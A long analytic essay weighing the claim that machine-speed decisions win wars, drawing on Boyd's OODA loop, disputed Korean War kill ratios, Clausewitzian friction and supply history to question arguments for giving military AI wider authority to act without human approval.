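# Does decision speed decide wars? The sceptical case and what it means for military AI

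## The claim that war now moves at machine speed

The machine-speed premise is the claim that war now moves, or soon will, too fast for human decisions, so a side that waits for them will lose. Many defence officials in the United States and Britain hold some version of it. They point to software that can sort drone footage, match targets to weapons and draft plans in minutes, and some of them conclude that armed forces must let such software act without waiting for people. Many historians and political scientists who study why armies win and lose doubt the premise. They argue that supply, organization, political will and accident matter more than speed, and that earlier advantages in information technology often helped less than the forces that had them expected.

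### The official case for speed

In a memorandum issued on 9 January, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026), Secretary Pete Hegseth told American commanders that military AI would be a race "and therefore speed wins". (The Department of War is the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense.) He told them to "measure and manage cycle time and adoption rates as decisive variables" and to accept that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment usually means how far an AI system does what its makers and users intend.

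That instruction covers two kinds of speed, adoption rate and cycle time. Most of the memorandum concerns adoption rate, or how soon new software reaches the troops. Hegseth wanted the latest commercial models in service within 30 days of their public release, and set up a monthly Barrier Removal Board with power to waive any requirement that is not law. Cycle time is closer to the speed of combat. Hegseth ordered monthly reports on "operational cycle-time metrics" for seven priority projects, one of which, Agent Network, is to develop AI agents for work "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". But the memorandum doesn't define the cycle or order that people be taken out of it. GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils 'Wartime Footing' for Military AI in Strategy Document* quotes Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, as saying that "speed defines victory in the AI era", but he went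 on to promise that the department would keep pace with the AI industry, which is again a matter of adoption. An army could adopt a new model every month and use it to plan more carefully at the old pace.

Five months later, President Trump added a reason to hurry. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, he wrote that America's competitors were using AI and autonomous technologies "with little regard for appropriate human oversight or civil liberties". He told agencies to remove barriers to rapid deployment, while ensuring that the systems they adopt are reliable and controllable and that commanders stay accountable for some of the consequences. He also gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09, its rules on autonomy in weapons. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) described the memorandum as a turn from "cautious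 governance first to speed of adoption first". Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, read it in much the same way and doubted that hurrying would help. They argued that competition depends more on how broadly a military integrates a capability than on who fields the most advanced system first.

British statements are more plainly about decisions in battle. In 2026 the headquarters of the Allied Rapid Reaction Corps, a NATO formation, ran an exercise from an abandoned platform under Charing Cross station in London, using an AI targeting and battle-management system called Asgard. The reporter for the British Army's magazine, Soldier (2026), came away convinced that the next war would be "a game of speed", which the force quickest to make combat decisions would survive. Ian Blair, a technical adviser on Asgard, said that if an enemy soldier needs five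 minutes to find and kill us, "we have to do it in four". Blair conceded that the army cannot make its people or weapons move much faster and can only speed up the process that connects them. General Sir Roly Walker, the head of the army, had already argued in The British Army Review's *Accelerating Modernisation* (2024) for a network linking any sensor to any weapon, to "gain decision advantage" and "master the kill-chain". The lead article in that issue, "The Army's 'Need for Speed'", is about how fast the army can re-equip.

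### Terms

Decision speed is how long a force takes to issue an order after receiving information. An artillery headquarters that hears of an enemy column at noon and orders fire at 12:04 has a decision speed of four minutes.

Tempo is the rate at which a force completes whole cycles of sensing, deciding, acting and assessing, relative to its enemy. Suppose the same headquarters needs twenty minutes to find a column, four to decide, thirty to move its guns and fire, and six to see what they hit. The cycle takes an hour. Software that cut the decision time to zero would shorten the cycle to 56 minutes, raising tempo by about 7 per cent if the enemy's pace stayed the same. If the decision had taken forty minutes of the hour, the same software would have tripled the tempo. When a cycle takes time *T* and the decision takes *d* of it, eliminating the decision time multiplies tempo by *T*/(*T*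 − *d*). A large gain in decision speed can therefore produce a small gain in tempo, and what Blair concedes about people and weapons limits how much any headquarters software can help.

The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it and assessing the result. For example, a drone spots a rocket launcher, an analyst confirms what it is, an officer approves the strike, an aircraft drops the bomb, and a second drone photographs the damage.

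Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian general and theorist, used the word "friction" for the accidents, errors, fatigue and uncertainty that make simple things hard in war. A battalion may take a wrong turn, lose an hour to a broken-down truck and arrive after dark, even though its orders were sensible and nobody was slow to decide.

Delegated authority means what an AI system may decide or do without a person approving each action, and it comes in degrees. A decision-support system, which gathers information and proposes targets or plans for people to approve, has no authority to use force, though it may have considerable influence over what those people see. An autonomous weapon is at the far end. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* defines it as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by ...". That definition also covers a gun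 that fires on incoming rockets by itself while a sailor watches, ready to override it. Usage is far from settled, and Tan (2026) complained in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that nobody in the American debate could agree on what "autonomous weapons" means, while the Pentagon was under orders to update its rules on them.

Soldiers also divide war into levels. The tactical level covers single fights, the operational level covers campaigns, and the strategic level covers the use of war for political ends. In Normandy in 1944, a company's assault on one bunker was tactical, the effort to break out of the beachhead was operational, and the Allied demand for Germany's unconditional surrender was strategic.

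### Four steps from speed to authority

Officials seldom lay out the whole argument in one place. Put together, it runs like this:

1. The side that decides faster gains an advantage.
2. People are the slowest part of the cycle.
3. Rivals will take people out of theirs.
4. AI systems therefore need wider delegated authority.

Michael Raska, a scholar of military innovation in Singapore, came close to making the full claim in RSIS's *Will AI-Driven "Super-OODA Loops" Revolutionise Military Strategy and Operations?* (2025). The title refers to the OODA loop, John Boyd's model of conflict as competing cycles of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. Raska wrote that human decision-making "often cannot keep up" with modern battlefields. He expected that within two decades AI would handle the fastest tasks, such as intercepting hypersonic missiles, by "bypassing traditional human oversight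 for machine-speed responses". He also acknowledged the critics' view that the fog and friction of war resist the logic of machine learning.

The first three steps are empirical, and evidence could show that they hold in all, some or no kinds of fighting. The last is a question of policy because it depends on which mistakes a state will accept to gain time, and measurements of speed alone cannot settle that.

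Officials offer real evidence that people are the slow part, but it mostly concerns clerical work. None of the delays in the following examples came from an officer deciding whether to strike. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) recounts that the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used the Maven Smart System, a targeting platform, to do with a team of 20 what had taken a team of 2,000 in 2003. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, praised Maven in a video that ABC 17 News reported on, and recalled that staff had previously spread the same work across "about eight or nine systems". In *AI is meant to speed up 'kill chain,' not control it*, Schogol (2026) reports that Joseph Votel, a retired general who once led US Central Command, remembered a shortage of analysts that left much of the intelligence unread.

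However, speeding up the clerical work makes human approval a larger share of the total time. If collating and checking take six hours and approval takes two minutes, approval is less than 1 per cent of the total. If collating and checking take only thirty seconds, the same two minutes are 80 per cent, and the approving officer looks like the bottleneck. Anyone who measures performance by cycle time will then be tempted to remove that officer. Saving those two minutes is critical against a missile in flight but makes no difference against a bridge.

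Authority can also pass to the machine without anyone delegating it. If targets arrive faster than people can examine them, people still formally approve them, but the software in effect makes the choice. Witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to secure human control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

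The claim about rivals has less support. Ross Coffman, a retired lieutenant general, told Schogol that China, Russia, North Korea and Iran all aim to replace humans with AI, and gave as an example a weapon that detects movement and fires by itself. Such a weapon would be dangerous, but it is weak evidence that Beijing would let software run a battle. Dean Korsak, a retired Air Force officer, pointed out in the same article that land mines have long killed without a human decision at that moment. Scale AI's *Agentic Warfare* warns that America may enter "a machine-speed fight with a dial-up mindset" while China's army moves ahead, but the company sells AI to the military and has an interest in raising alarm. Trump's claim in NSPM-11 comes without public evidence.

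Each side can read the other's hedging as intent, and a foreign planner could cite American preparations as proof of the same charge. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, said in April that autonomous weapons would be a "key and essential part of everything we do" (Defense One, *Autonomous weapons will be 'key part' of US warfare*, 2026). Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that by December the Pentagon was working to internal deadlines for a new Autonomous Warfare Command.

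Many who accept the case for speed stop short of delegating authority to AI. Admiral Brad Cooper, whom Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco quote, wrote in March 2026, during the war with Iran, that AI can turn hours or days of work into seconds. In the same post, he wrote that humans "will always make final decisions on what to shoot". Trump told *Time* that lethal decisions would stay with a human, saying "I wouldn't allow AI to do it" (quoted in Good Morning America, 2026). David Deptula, who planned the air attacks of the 1991 Gulf War, told Schogol that he drew the line between AI that supports the kill chain and AI that controls it.

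That line has been moving, though. At a government symposium in 2024, Craig Martell, then the Pentagon's AI chief, said of always having a human in the loop for every autonomous decision, "I don't think that's possible ..." (The Washington Times, 2024). *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that an unpublished American targeting doctrine of April 2026 would let AI start certain steps of the targeting process under a person's supervision. Under existing rules, a human operator starts each step. The report includes a defence official's assurance that the Pentagon's AI tools do not select and strike targets on their own. The formal standards leave room for further change, because the degree of human control considered "appropriate" can shrink while the wording stays the same. The Cove, an Australian Army website, quotes the American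 standard as "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and the British one as "appropriate human oversight".

### What speed is supposed to win

The slogan "speed wins" could mean that the faster side wins single engagements, campaigns or wars, and people who use it often shift between these meanings. Blair's remark about four minutes and five describes an engagement in which two forces hunt each other and the first to fire probably lives. Blair's next sentence, "If we want to win, we have to be faster", is not limited to engagements, and Blair offered the war in Ukraine as proof.

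An advantage that wins engagements helps win campaigns and wars only if the gains accumulate. They may accumulate, because a force that destroys guns faster than it loses them faces fewer guns the next day. An enemy who keeps responding to a situation that has already changed may also lose the ability to coordinate its forces, roughly as Boyd's followers expect. But a campaign also gives the slower side time to dig in, disperse, bring up reserves and learn, and the faster side may run out of shells. A government can also lose engagement after engagement and still refuse to make peace. Dogfights and artillery duels are therefore weak evidence about campaigns unless someone shows that the gains accumulate.

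"Decides" is also ambiguous. It could mean that speed is necessary for victory, so that no slower side ever wins, or that it is sufficient, so that the faster side always wins. One well-documented exception would refute either claim. The modest reading is that speed contributes to victory, so that between two forces alike in numbers, supply, skill and resolve, the faster has the better chance. A single case cannot refute this. Testing it takes many comparisons, and the interesting result is the size of the effect, which could be anything from trivial to overwhelming.

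People who hold the premise use all of these senses. Blair's "have to be" implies that speed is necessary. The *Soldier* reporter treats it as sufficient, saying that the fastest force "will be the one that survives". Raska wrote only that a faster and more effective cycle makes success more likely, which treats speed as a contributing factor alongside the quality of decisions.

Most sceptics accept much of the claim about engagements, and few would ask a ship's captain to approve each shot at an incoming missile. They deny that speed is either necessary or sufficient for winning campaigns or wars, and where they allow that it contributes, they think the contribution is small compared with supply, organization and political will. A feature in The Nation (2026) puts this bluntly, stating that "technology alone does not win wars" and citing the electronic battlefield in Vietnam and the networked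 forces in Iraq and Afghanistan. Few officials would say that technology alone does win wars, so this does not address the stronger case for speed. The harder disagreement is over how much speed adds to a campaign when other factors are roughly equal, and whether that gain would outweigh the errors that come with letting machines act without human approval.

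## The OODA loop and the air combat behind it

The idea that a faster side can make its enemy collapse, not just shoot first, owes much to John Boyd (1927–1997). Boyd was an American fighter pilot who retired from the air force as a colonel in 1975 and spent the next two decades reading military history and lecturing on it. He wrote very little and mostly gave briefings, some of them hours long, which he kept changing. His *A Discourse on Winning and Losing* (2018), which Grant Hammond edited after Boyd's death, collects the slides. According to the foreword of a later edition from Marine Corps University, war colleges and business schools still teach his ideas.

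### How the loop works

In a dogfight, a pilot begins the four-step OODA loop by observing a speck above a ridge. The pilot then orients, or makes sense of the speck, judging from its shape, from training and from last week's fights that it is an enemy fighter starting to turn. The pilot decides on a climbing turn to the left, then acts by pulling the stick. The enemy reacts, the pilot observes the reaction, and the cycle starts again.

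Boyd drew a fuller version in June 1995. In that diagram a decision is a hypothesis and an action is a test of it, so feedback runs from both back to observation. Two more paths run from orientation, one back to observation, because experience guides where a pilot looks, and one straight to action, because a practised pilot can break left without deliberating. Orientation combines inherited traits, culture, past experience and new information. Boyd called it "the most important part of the OODA loop" because it shapes how people observe, decide and act.

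The diagram came late. Boyd was still describing a straight sequence of four steps in 1989, according to Slightly East of New's *Deep Dive into the OODA Loop*, and that simple version is the one that spread.

Boyd advised his audiences to run at a faster tempo than the enemy or, better, to get "inside" the enemy's loop. Suppose one pilot needs three seconds for a cycle and the other needs six. By the time the slower pilot acts, the faster one has moved twice, and the situation the slower pilot is responding to no longer exists. But the slower pilot looks again at the start of every cycle, so the picture is six seconds old on the tenth move, just as it was on the first. For the slower side to collapse, some disadvantage has to accumulate. It could be position, if each late turn leaves the slower aircraft a little further in front of the other's guns, or confusion, which Boyd emphasized most.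 He expected the slower side to lose any mental picture that matched events, and then to over-react and under-react until its organization broke down. This is a psychological claim, and a difference in cycle times doesn't establish it.

Boyd wanted to stretch out the enemy's time as well as compress his own side's. A force can stretch out an enemy's time by deceiving it, without acting any faster itself.

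### Sabres and MiGs over Korea

Boyd's slides offer three examples of a faster cycle at work: the German defeat of France in 1940, an Israeli raid in 1976, and the fights between American F-86 Sabres and Soviet-built MiG-15s in the Korean War. The Korean example persuaded people because it came with a kill ratio. At the end of the war, the American air command in the Far East reported that Sabres had shot down ten MiGs for every Sabre lost. Robinson's *The Korean War and the OODA Loop* traces how Boyd and his followers used that figure and how historians have since lowered it.

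The ratio puzzled Boyd because the MiG climbed and accelerated faster and could fly higher. American pilots were generally better trained, but he did not think training could explain a ratio of ten to one. He credited two features of the Sabre. Its bubble canopy gave the pilot a clearer view, which helped with observing and orienting. Its hydraulic controls, which he compared to power steering, let the pilot switch manoeuvres faster and so shortened the time between decision and action.

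Later estimates of the ratio vary widely. Robinson collects them from the air force officer Walter Kross and the historians Kenneth Werrell, Douglas Dildy and Warren Thompson (writing together), and Thomas McKelvey Cleaver.

| Estimate | MiG-15s destroyed per F-86 lost |
|---|---|
| American air command, end of the war | 10 |
| Boyd, 1977 | 11 (from a range of 10 to 14) |
| Kross, 1985 | 4.9 up to December 1952; 20 in the last six months |
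| Werrell, 2005 | 8.2 overall; 13 in 1953 |
| Dildy and Thompson, 2012 | 5.8 overall; 1.4 against two elite Soviet divisions; 9.1 against everyone else |
| Cleaver, 2019 | 1.1 to 1.5 |

Part of the disagreement is over how to count losses and kills. Cleaver found that the Americans did not record a Sabre as a combat loss if it got home, even if it never flew again. By 1952 they were also accepting gun-camera film as proof of a kill when nobody had seen the MiG go down. Michael Napier, another historian, refused to offer a corrected ratio. He argued that the MiGs were there to stop bombers and that they fought ten types of aircraft besides the Sabre.

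Robinson concludes that the ten-to-one kill ratio was propaganda and that the Sabres came out only slightly ahead. His evidence doesn't support going that far, because Dildy and Thompson's figure of nearly six to one would still need explaining. Their breakdown by opponent is stronger evidence against Boyd's account than a lower overall ratio would be. The Sabre had a bubble canopy against every opponent, yet its kill ratio was more than six times as high against ordinary pilots as against the best Soviet divisions. Pilot skill may not explain the whole difference, because the elite divisions left early in 1952 and later Sabres had more responsive controls, which fits Boyd's theory. But those later Sabres also had a radar gunsight, and there were more of them.

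Pilot experience explains the pattern more simply. The Soviets rotated whole units, so they replaced the two elite divisions with two inexperienced ones that had no veterans to teach them. According to the Russian historian Igor Seidov, almost half of the MiGs that the new divisions lost between January and August 1952 were taking off or landing, and Sabres were waiting above the airfields. Other MiGs flipped into a spin at very high speed because of a design flaw, and some Sabre pilots received credit for kills without opening fire. Secrecy also kept Soviet pilots from chasing damaged Sabres out to sea.

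A follower of Boyd could argue that some of these cases fit his theory. A pilot ambushed by a Sabre while landing observed his enemy too late, and a veteran's experience is part of orientation. But if eyesight, training, surprise and good controls all count as a faster loop, any win can be explained by one. Testing the theory would require measuring cycle time independently of who won. Boyd instead inferred the Sabre's faster cycle from its design and its score.

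Boyd's own experience in Korea may have made the kill ratio easier to believe. He flew 29 missions from late March 1953, when Sabres were plentiful and Soviet pilots were avoiding fights because they expected a ceasefire. A year earlier, the American ace James Jabara had told a Royal Air Force audience that the two sides were losing about equal numbers of jets.

Roger Spiller, of the US Army's staff college, raised the problem with Boyd in an unpublished critique in the early 1980s. He wrote that the loop rested on the Sabre and the MiG, and that nobody had openly challenged the basic data, but that classified information might cast doubt on it. He also wrote that Boyd knew of this information and had discounted it. Boyd replied that the loop came from anomalies in the flight tests of two prototype fighters of the 1970s, the YF-16 and YF-17. He described the information Spiller mentioned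 only as University of Chicago work on the Korean War, and did not contest what Spiller had written about the data.

A reviewer for the Marine Corps Association accepts Boyd's account of the loop's origin, and Boyd may well have been right. That does not strengthen the evidence, because the example he presented to audiences was Korea. Boyd stopped quoting a ratio during the 1980s, but his followers went on quoting ten to one, and the strategist Colin Gray cited that figure when he praised the loop as grand theory.

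Even in the air, a pilot could win without manoeuvring faster than his enemy. Robinson has also written about Erich Hartmann, the German pilot who holds the record with 352 official kills, most of them on the Eastern Front. Hartmann had his own four-step cycle: see, decide, attack, break. If he could not surprise an enemy, he pulled away and waited, which he called a coffee break. He avoided the turning dogfights that Boyd set out to win.

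### Why a duel is a poor model of a campaign

A pilot in a duel faces one opponent, learns within seconds whether a move has worked, and carries all the fuel and ammunition needed for the fight. Few commanders have any of these advantages. Daniels (2021), in *Speeding Up the OODA Loop with AI*, doubts that the loop scales beyond its original setting. A large force contains many people whose loops run at different speeds and depend on one another, so things can go wrong in more places.

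Cavanaugh (2021), in *The Weakness of OODA*, adds that winning individual fights is not enough to win a war. The coalition defeated Saddam Hussein's army in a hundred hours in 1991, yet few people would call the following three decades of Western policy in Iraq a success. Cavanaugh's other example is North Korea, which can attack without the slow persuasion that democracies need and still doesn't get what it wants. These examples are reasonable evidence that speed is not sufficient. But North Korea is far poorer than its enemies, so its case is weak evidence about speed between well-matched sides.

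The broadest attack on speed as a general rule was Thomas Hughes's "The Cult of the Quick", published in *Aerospace Power Journal* in winter 2001. Hughes, who taught at the Air War College, counted at least 22 references to speed as an advantage in the US Air Force's 85-page basic doctrine. He thought officers were confusing time with speed, when patience is also a way of using time. He noticed that two generals who had quarrelled throughout the 1999 air war over Kosovo agreed afterwards that NATO should have struck harder sooner. The armed forces had at first resisted Boyd, partly because lessons from dogfights did not translate easily into guidance for campaigns. In Hughes's account, the services accepted Boyd's ideas in the 1990s, once they believed that precision weapons had made the tactical, operational and strategic levels less distinct.

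Hughes drew one of his counter-examples from the American Civil War. The Union's Anaconda Plan favoured squeezing the Confederacy slowly, while the weaker South wanted a quick result on the battlefield. He made a similar point about Germany and Japan, which planned for fast wars in the 1940s but lost long ones.

These cases refute the claim that the side in a hurry always wins, but they do not address decision speed. A government may plan a years-long blockade while its captains have only minutes to decide whether to chase a ship. The Union also had more men and factories, so its victory cannot show that patience won the war. Hughes granted that his sketches of past wars were not infallible. He wanted commanders to be free to slow down, but he did not want slow armies.

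An enemy may also not need a quick result. William Lind, who did much to popularise the loop, made this point about Afghanistan in a comment on Kummer's *A few thoughts on "Speed versus Quickness"* (2025). He called the Taliban's loop "almost geologic" and thought it had won because the Americans needed the war to end and the Taliban did not. He said the Taliban had stretched the American loop "out to infinity". This explanation keeps Boyd's vocabulary without the prediction that the faster cycle wins.

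The most important criticism for AI is Daniels's warning that an emphasis on rapid action can make the effects of faulty observation and orientation worse. Suppose one in five of the targets a headquarters identifies as rocket launchers is a decoy, and it learns of each mistake an hour later. It will waste about two missiles before the first correction arrives if it makes ten strikes an hour, and about twenty if it makes a hundred. Faster decisions help only if feedback speeds up too, and feedback often depends on a drone getting back over the target or on smoke clearing.

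### The case for a subtler Boyd

Boyd's defenders say that he never prized raw speed. Hammond explains that "rapidity", in Boyd's sense, included knowing when to slow down. James Johnson, a scholar of strategy writing for CSIS, thinks that both critics and enthusiasts have overlooked orientation, and reads the loop as a description of how organizations adapt to uncertainty. Kummer would rather people talked less about the loop, and prefers Boyd's order of priorities, "People, Ideas, and Hardware". Even Hughes conceded in his notes that Boyd treated speed as relative to the enemy and allowed it to vary, and that the Pentagon had missed this.

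Cavanaugh dismisses this defence, arguing that if Boyd wanted people to understand him he should have written clearly. Boyd's slides partly support both sides. In the 1987 set he urged a faster tempo but also ranked orientation above the other steps, so his followers did not invent the subtler reading to rescue him. But armed forces adopted the simpler reading. The Marine Corps tells its officers that whoever decides consistently faster "gains a tremendous, often decisive advantage".

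The defence also makes Boyd less useful to anyone arguing for machine speed. He wanted to speed up the cycle by reducing the time spent waiting for orders, with people still making the decisions. Commanders and subordinates would share an outlook and trust one another enough that junior officers could act on a commander's intent without detailed instructions.

### From a loop to a line

Whether automation fits Boyd's theory depends on how it affects orientation. White (2026), deputy director of the Center for Strategic Leadership at the US Army War College, argues that automation is turning the loop into a one-way sequence he calls "predict-act".

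White describes the change in three stages. First, software merges observation and orientation into recognition, as when an F-35 fuses its sensor feeds into one picture on the pilot's visor. Next, the software estimates days ahead where an enemy is likely to dig in. In the last stage, the system acts once its confidence in a forecast passes a threshold, and the only human decision is the earlier one that set the threshold. Such a predict-act system is meant to win by pre-empting the enemy, rather than by cycling faster as Boyd's pilot did, and it can do this without needing to explain why the enemy is about to move.

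White worries that an enemy could feed such a system false signals, and that a model trained on past data will miss a move nobody has made before. Two of these systems might also trigger each other, which he compares to the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when trading algorithms erased roughly a trillion dollars in stock market value in minutes.

His examples of the last stage are narrower than his thesis. They are automated air defences and Ukrainian drones that steer themselves through the final approach when jamming cuts the link to the pilot. For larger operations he cites software that proposes courses of action with confidence levels, which a person can still reject. "Line" is also slightly too strong, because a homing drone keeps correcting its course, which is a kind of feedback, although these corrections do not revise the judgment that the vehicle ahead is an enemy tank.

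A reader of White's article put the problem better in a comment, writing that recognition software improves observation and may bypass orientation. The reader called the software's confidence score "calcified history", because it is the product of training data and labels that people chose months or years before the fight. On this view, an automated system has an orientation in Boyd's sense, but its makers set it in advance, and an enemy who works it out can exploit it until someone retrains the model.

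Boyd's theory therefore offers limited support to officials who want machines to act alone. It suits them best where the enemy's behaviour is familiar, the right response is known and people are physically too slow to make it. The Korean case would not support delegating authority to machines even if the ten-to-one ratio had been accurate, because the Sabre's canopy and hydraulics helped the pilot see and steer, but the pilot still made the decisions. In military AI, the Sabre is at most a precedent for decision-support systems.

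White thinks the shift to predict-act is under way regardless and wants commanders to govern it. They would require near-certainty from the software in a tense stand-off and accept less in a fast defensive fight. Automated systems would default to restraint under uncertainty, and staffs would have to reconstruct machine-made plans by hand in random checks. These measures rely on human judgments made before the fight, and they work as long as the fight resembles the one the commander expected. When it no longer does, someone has to notice and reset the certainty threshold, and until then the system will keep using the old one.

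## Friction, supply and political will

However well a commander sets such a threshold, the software only produces an order sooner. Troops still have to carry it out, and they may get lost, arrive late or run short of fuel. Even if they succeed, the enemy government may fight on. Sceptics of the machine-speed premise can draw on theory about each of these obstacles, though none of it rules out speed as a factor.

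### Friction

"Everything is very simple in War, but the simplest thing is difficult," Clausewitz wrote in *On War*. He illustrated friction with a traveller who expects to cover two more stages before nightfall, an easy trip with fresh horses and a good road. But the next station has no horses, or bad ones, the country turns hilly, night falls, and he is glad to reach miserable lodgings late.

An army consists of individuals, he went on, though it looks like one machine, and even the least important person in it can cause a delay. Danger and exhaustion make this worse, and chance adds incidents that nobody could have predicted. Fog can hide the enemy or keep a report from reaching the general. Rain can make a three-hour march take eight. Better sensors and faster software could help commanders find the enemy and get reports in fog, but they would do little to speed up a march in the rain.

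Watts (2004), a retired American air force officer, argued in *Clausewitzian Friction and Future War* that friction has causes no technology can remove. He was responding to Admiral William Owens and others, who expected in the 1990s that information technology would nearly abolish it. People under stress can absorb only so much information, some of what matters is always in another place or another person's head, and small gaps between a plan and reality can grow into large ones. If technology suppresses friction in one area, Watts argued, it will "simply balloon in others". A network that shows commanders more also gives the enemy more to falsify, and people may have to make life-or-death decisions in less time on a more transparent battlefield. Gardner (2024), in *Clausewitzian Friction and Twenty-First-Century War*, similarly thinks that newer sensors, networks and autonomous systems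 reduce some kinds of friction, amplify others and may add new ones.

Watts took much of his evidence from the 1991 Gulf War, which he had helped the air force to study. The American-led coalition had laser-guided bombs, stealth aircraft and a radar plane that could track vehicles across a wide area. Even so, some bomber crews turned back on the third day because they could not find their refuelling tankers. More than half of the stealth strikes planned for the second and third nights failed because of low cloud over Baghdad. By the last days of the war, the coalition had identified fewer than half of the sites in Iraq's nuclear programme. Laser guidance had largely solved the problem of hitting targets, but the coalition still had to identify them, and faster decisions at headquarters would not have helped it bomb sites it did not know about.

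Sometimes a commander has plenty of time to act but holds a false belief. News of the attack on Pearl Harbor reached Manila nine or ten hours before Japanese aircraft struck there. Watts, drawing on Roberta Wohlstetter's study of Pearl Harbor, explains that American commanders in the Philippines did not hurry, partly because their intelligence service wrongly thought Japan's Zero fighter could not reach them from Formosa.

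Watts defines friction broadly, though. He includes bad weather, poor intelligence and the failure to turn a victory into a stable peace, so every war will have some friction, and finding it in 1991 proves little about how far technology had reduced it. He acknowledges the objection that the concept is too broad. To estimate the amount of friction, he compares 1991 with Germany's conquest of France in 1940 and judges that the winner's advantage over the loser was about as large in both. But he uses only two campaigns, both lopsided, and his measures are rough.

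One of those measures favours the advocates of speed. Watts estimated that in both campaigns the winners made about two moves for every one the losers made. He also thought that the difference in friction between the two sides matters more than the total. If so, the persistence of friction does not refute the case for speed, because a force only needs to be less hampered than its enemy. But the two campaigns cannot show that quick decisions produced the gap in moves. The Germans came through the Ardennes, where the Allies least expected them, and the Iraqis had endured 39 days of bombing before the ground attack began. Surprise and bombing both slow a headquarters down, so the losers were slow partly because they were already losing.

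### A twelve-hour cycle

For a ground force that has to march and be resupplied, total cycle time is roughly

*T* = sensing + deciding + moving + supplying + assessing.

The table shows what happens to an invented brigade with a twelve-hour cycle, first if software cuts the decision to one minute, and then if it also speeds up everything else.

| Step | Original | Faster decision only | Every step faster |
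|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing | 30 min | 30 min | 10 min |
| Deciding | 1 h | 1 min | 1 min |
| Moving | 6 h | 6 h | 5 h |
| Supplying | 4 h | 4 h | 3 h |
| Assessing | 30 min | 30 min | 10 min |
| **Whole cycle** | **12 h** | **11 h 1 min** | **8 h 21 min** |

Making decisions sixty times faster shortens the cycle by about 8 per cent, so the brigade completes nearly 22 cycles in ten days instead of 20. Engineers who cut the marching time by a sixth, perhaps by repairing a bridge, would shorten the cycle slightly more.

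The sum assumes that each step starts when the last one ends, but real armies overlap them. If the fuel trucks travel with the column and supplying takes no extra time, the original cycle is eight hours and the faster decision saves about 12 per cent of it. Missile defence has no moving or supplying steps, so the share saved is much larger. But haste can lengthen later steps. If the one-minute decision sends the brigade down the wrong road one time in ten, and each mistake adds six hours, the average loss is 36 minutes, more than half of the time the software saved.

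One objection to the sceptical case is that AI could speed up more than the decision. Even the political scientist Jon Lindsay, a sceptic, allows in *The More Dismal Science* (2024) that AI might make logistics, planning and the coordination of forces more efficient. The last column of the table shows the possible effect, with a cycle that is 30 per cent shorter and a tempo that is 44 per cent higher.

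That is a large gain, but nearly three-quarters of the time saved comes from steps other than deciding. Software that routes fuel trucks or sorts drone footage needs no authority to use force. The reply is therefore a good argument for putting AI into armies, but a much weaker one for letting it act without approval.

### What supply allows

The Israeli historian Martin van Creveld wrote the best-known study of how supply limits strategy, *Supplying War*, in 1977. In its *Introduction* (van Creveld, 2023, online edition), he complained that armies in history books seem able to move in any direction at almost any speed once their commanders decide to. He thought that forgetting the real limits on movement had probably ruined many more campaigns than the enemy had. In the closing chapter, *Logistics in perspective* (van Creveld, 2023), he estimated, without measuring it, that logistics makes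 up "as much as nine tenths of the business of war".

Supply has not always been so tight a constraint. Book and Sword's *Some Thoughts on van Creveld's "Supplying War"* (2021) cites van Creveld's figures for the Franco-Prussian War of 1870–71, in which the Prussians fired only 56 rounds per infantryman and 199 per gun, fewer than they had set out with. By 1914 armies needed a constant flow of shells and spare parts, and so depended on railways. In North Africa in 1941 and 1942 the German general Erwin Rommel had to truck everything along a single coast road from Tripoli or Benghazi, so quicker orders to advance would have worn out his tyres sooner. On van Creveld's account, Rommel received trucks and fuel generously, but Germany and Italy could not spare enough trucks to cover the distance.

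Ryan Baker's dissertation, *Logistics and Military Power*, turns this kind of observation into a testable theory. Its central claim is that an army cannot seize and hold ground without enough supply capacity. The capacity it needs depends mainly on the distance to the objective, how fast its combat units use up supplies, and how fast they move relative to the units that supply them. A higher tempo can make the supply problem worse by increasing the last two.

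Suppose the invented brigade uses 300 tonnes of supplies per cycle and its trucks deliver 600 tonnes a day. It can then sustain at most two cycles a day, which is already the pace of its original twelve-hour cycle. With the faster decision it would need about 650 tonnes a day. It could draw on its stocks for a while, but then it would have to wait for the trucks, and the 8 per cent gain would disappear.

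Baker tested the theory on the German invasion of the Soviet Union in 1941, the Chinese and North Korean defence against a United Nations offensive in early 1951, and the 1991 campaign in Iraq. Three chosen cases can support a claim that something is necessary, but we can't use them to estimate how often supply, rather than the enemy, stops an advance.

Historians also disagree about why supply fails. Van Creveld blamed Germany's troubles in 1941 mainly on the wider gauge of Soviet railways. Davie (2024), in *A Response to 'Russia's Iron Horse and its Logistic Limitation'*, points out that the Germans had converted 16,000 kilometres of track by August. He attributes the later trouble to unrepaired signals and locomotive depots, and to a campaign that lasted much longer than planned. Davie's correction changes the explanation, but the Germans still could not get enough supplies forward.

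The Red Army kept up pressure without shortening its cycle. According to Davie, it planned each offensive to last about ten days and advance about 150 kilometres, or 300 for a tank army, using supplies stockpiled beforehand. Typically four army groups in a sector took turns, with one attacking while the others prepared. If each offensive lasts ten days, each group attacks only once in forty days, but the enemy faces a new attack every ten. An army with enough formations can therefore attack often even if each formation is slow to prepare.

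Davie also gives the best counter-example to the supply argument, the Vistula–Oder offensive of 1945. Soviet troops advanced so fast that the Germans had no time to wreck the railways or empty their depots. The attackers captured a working railway line with its trains, reopened a bridge over the Vistula in eight days instead of the expected eighteen, and lived partly off German stores on a 450-kilometre march to the Oder. Moving faster made supply easier, an effect missed by simply adding up separate steps. However, the speed that mattered was that of the breakthrough, the pursuit and the bridge repairs, which followed a long build-up.

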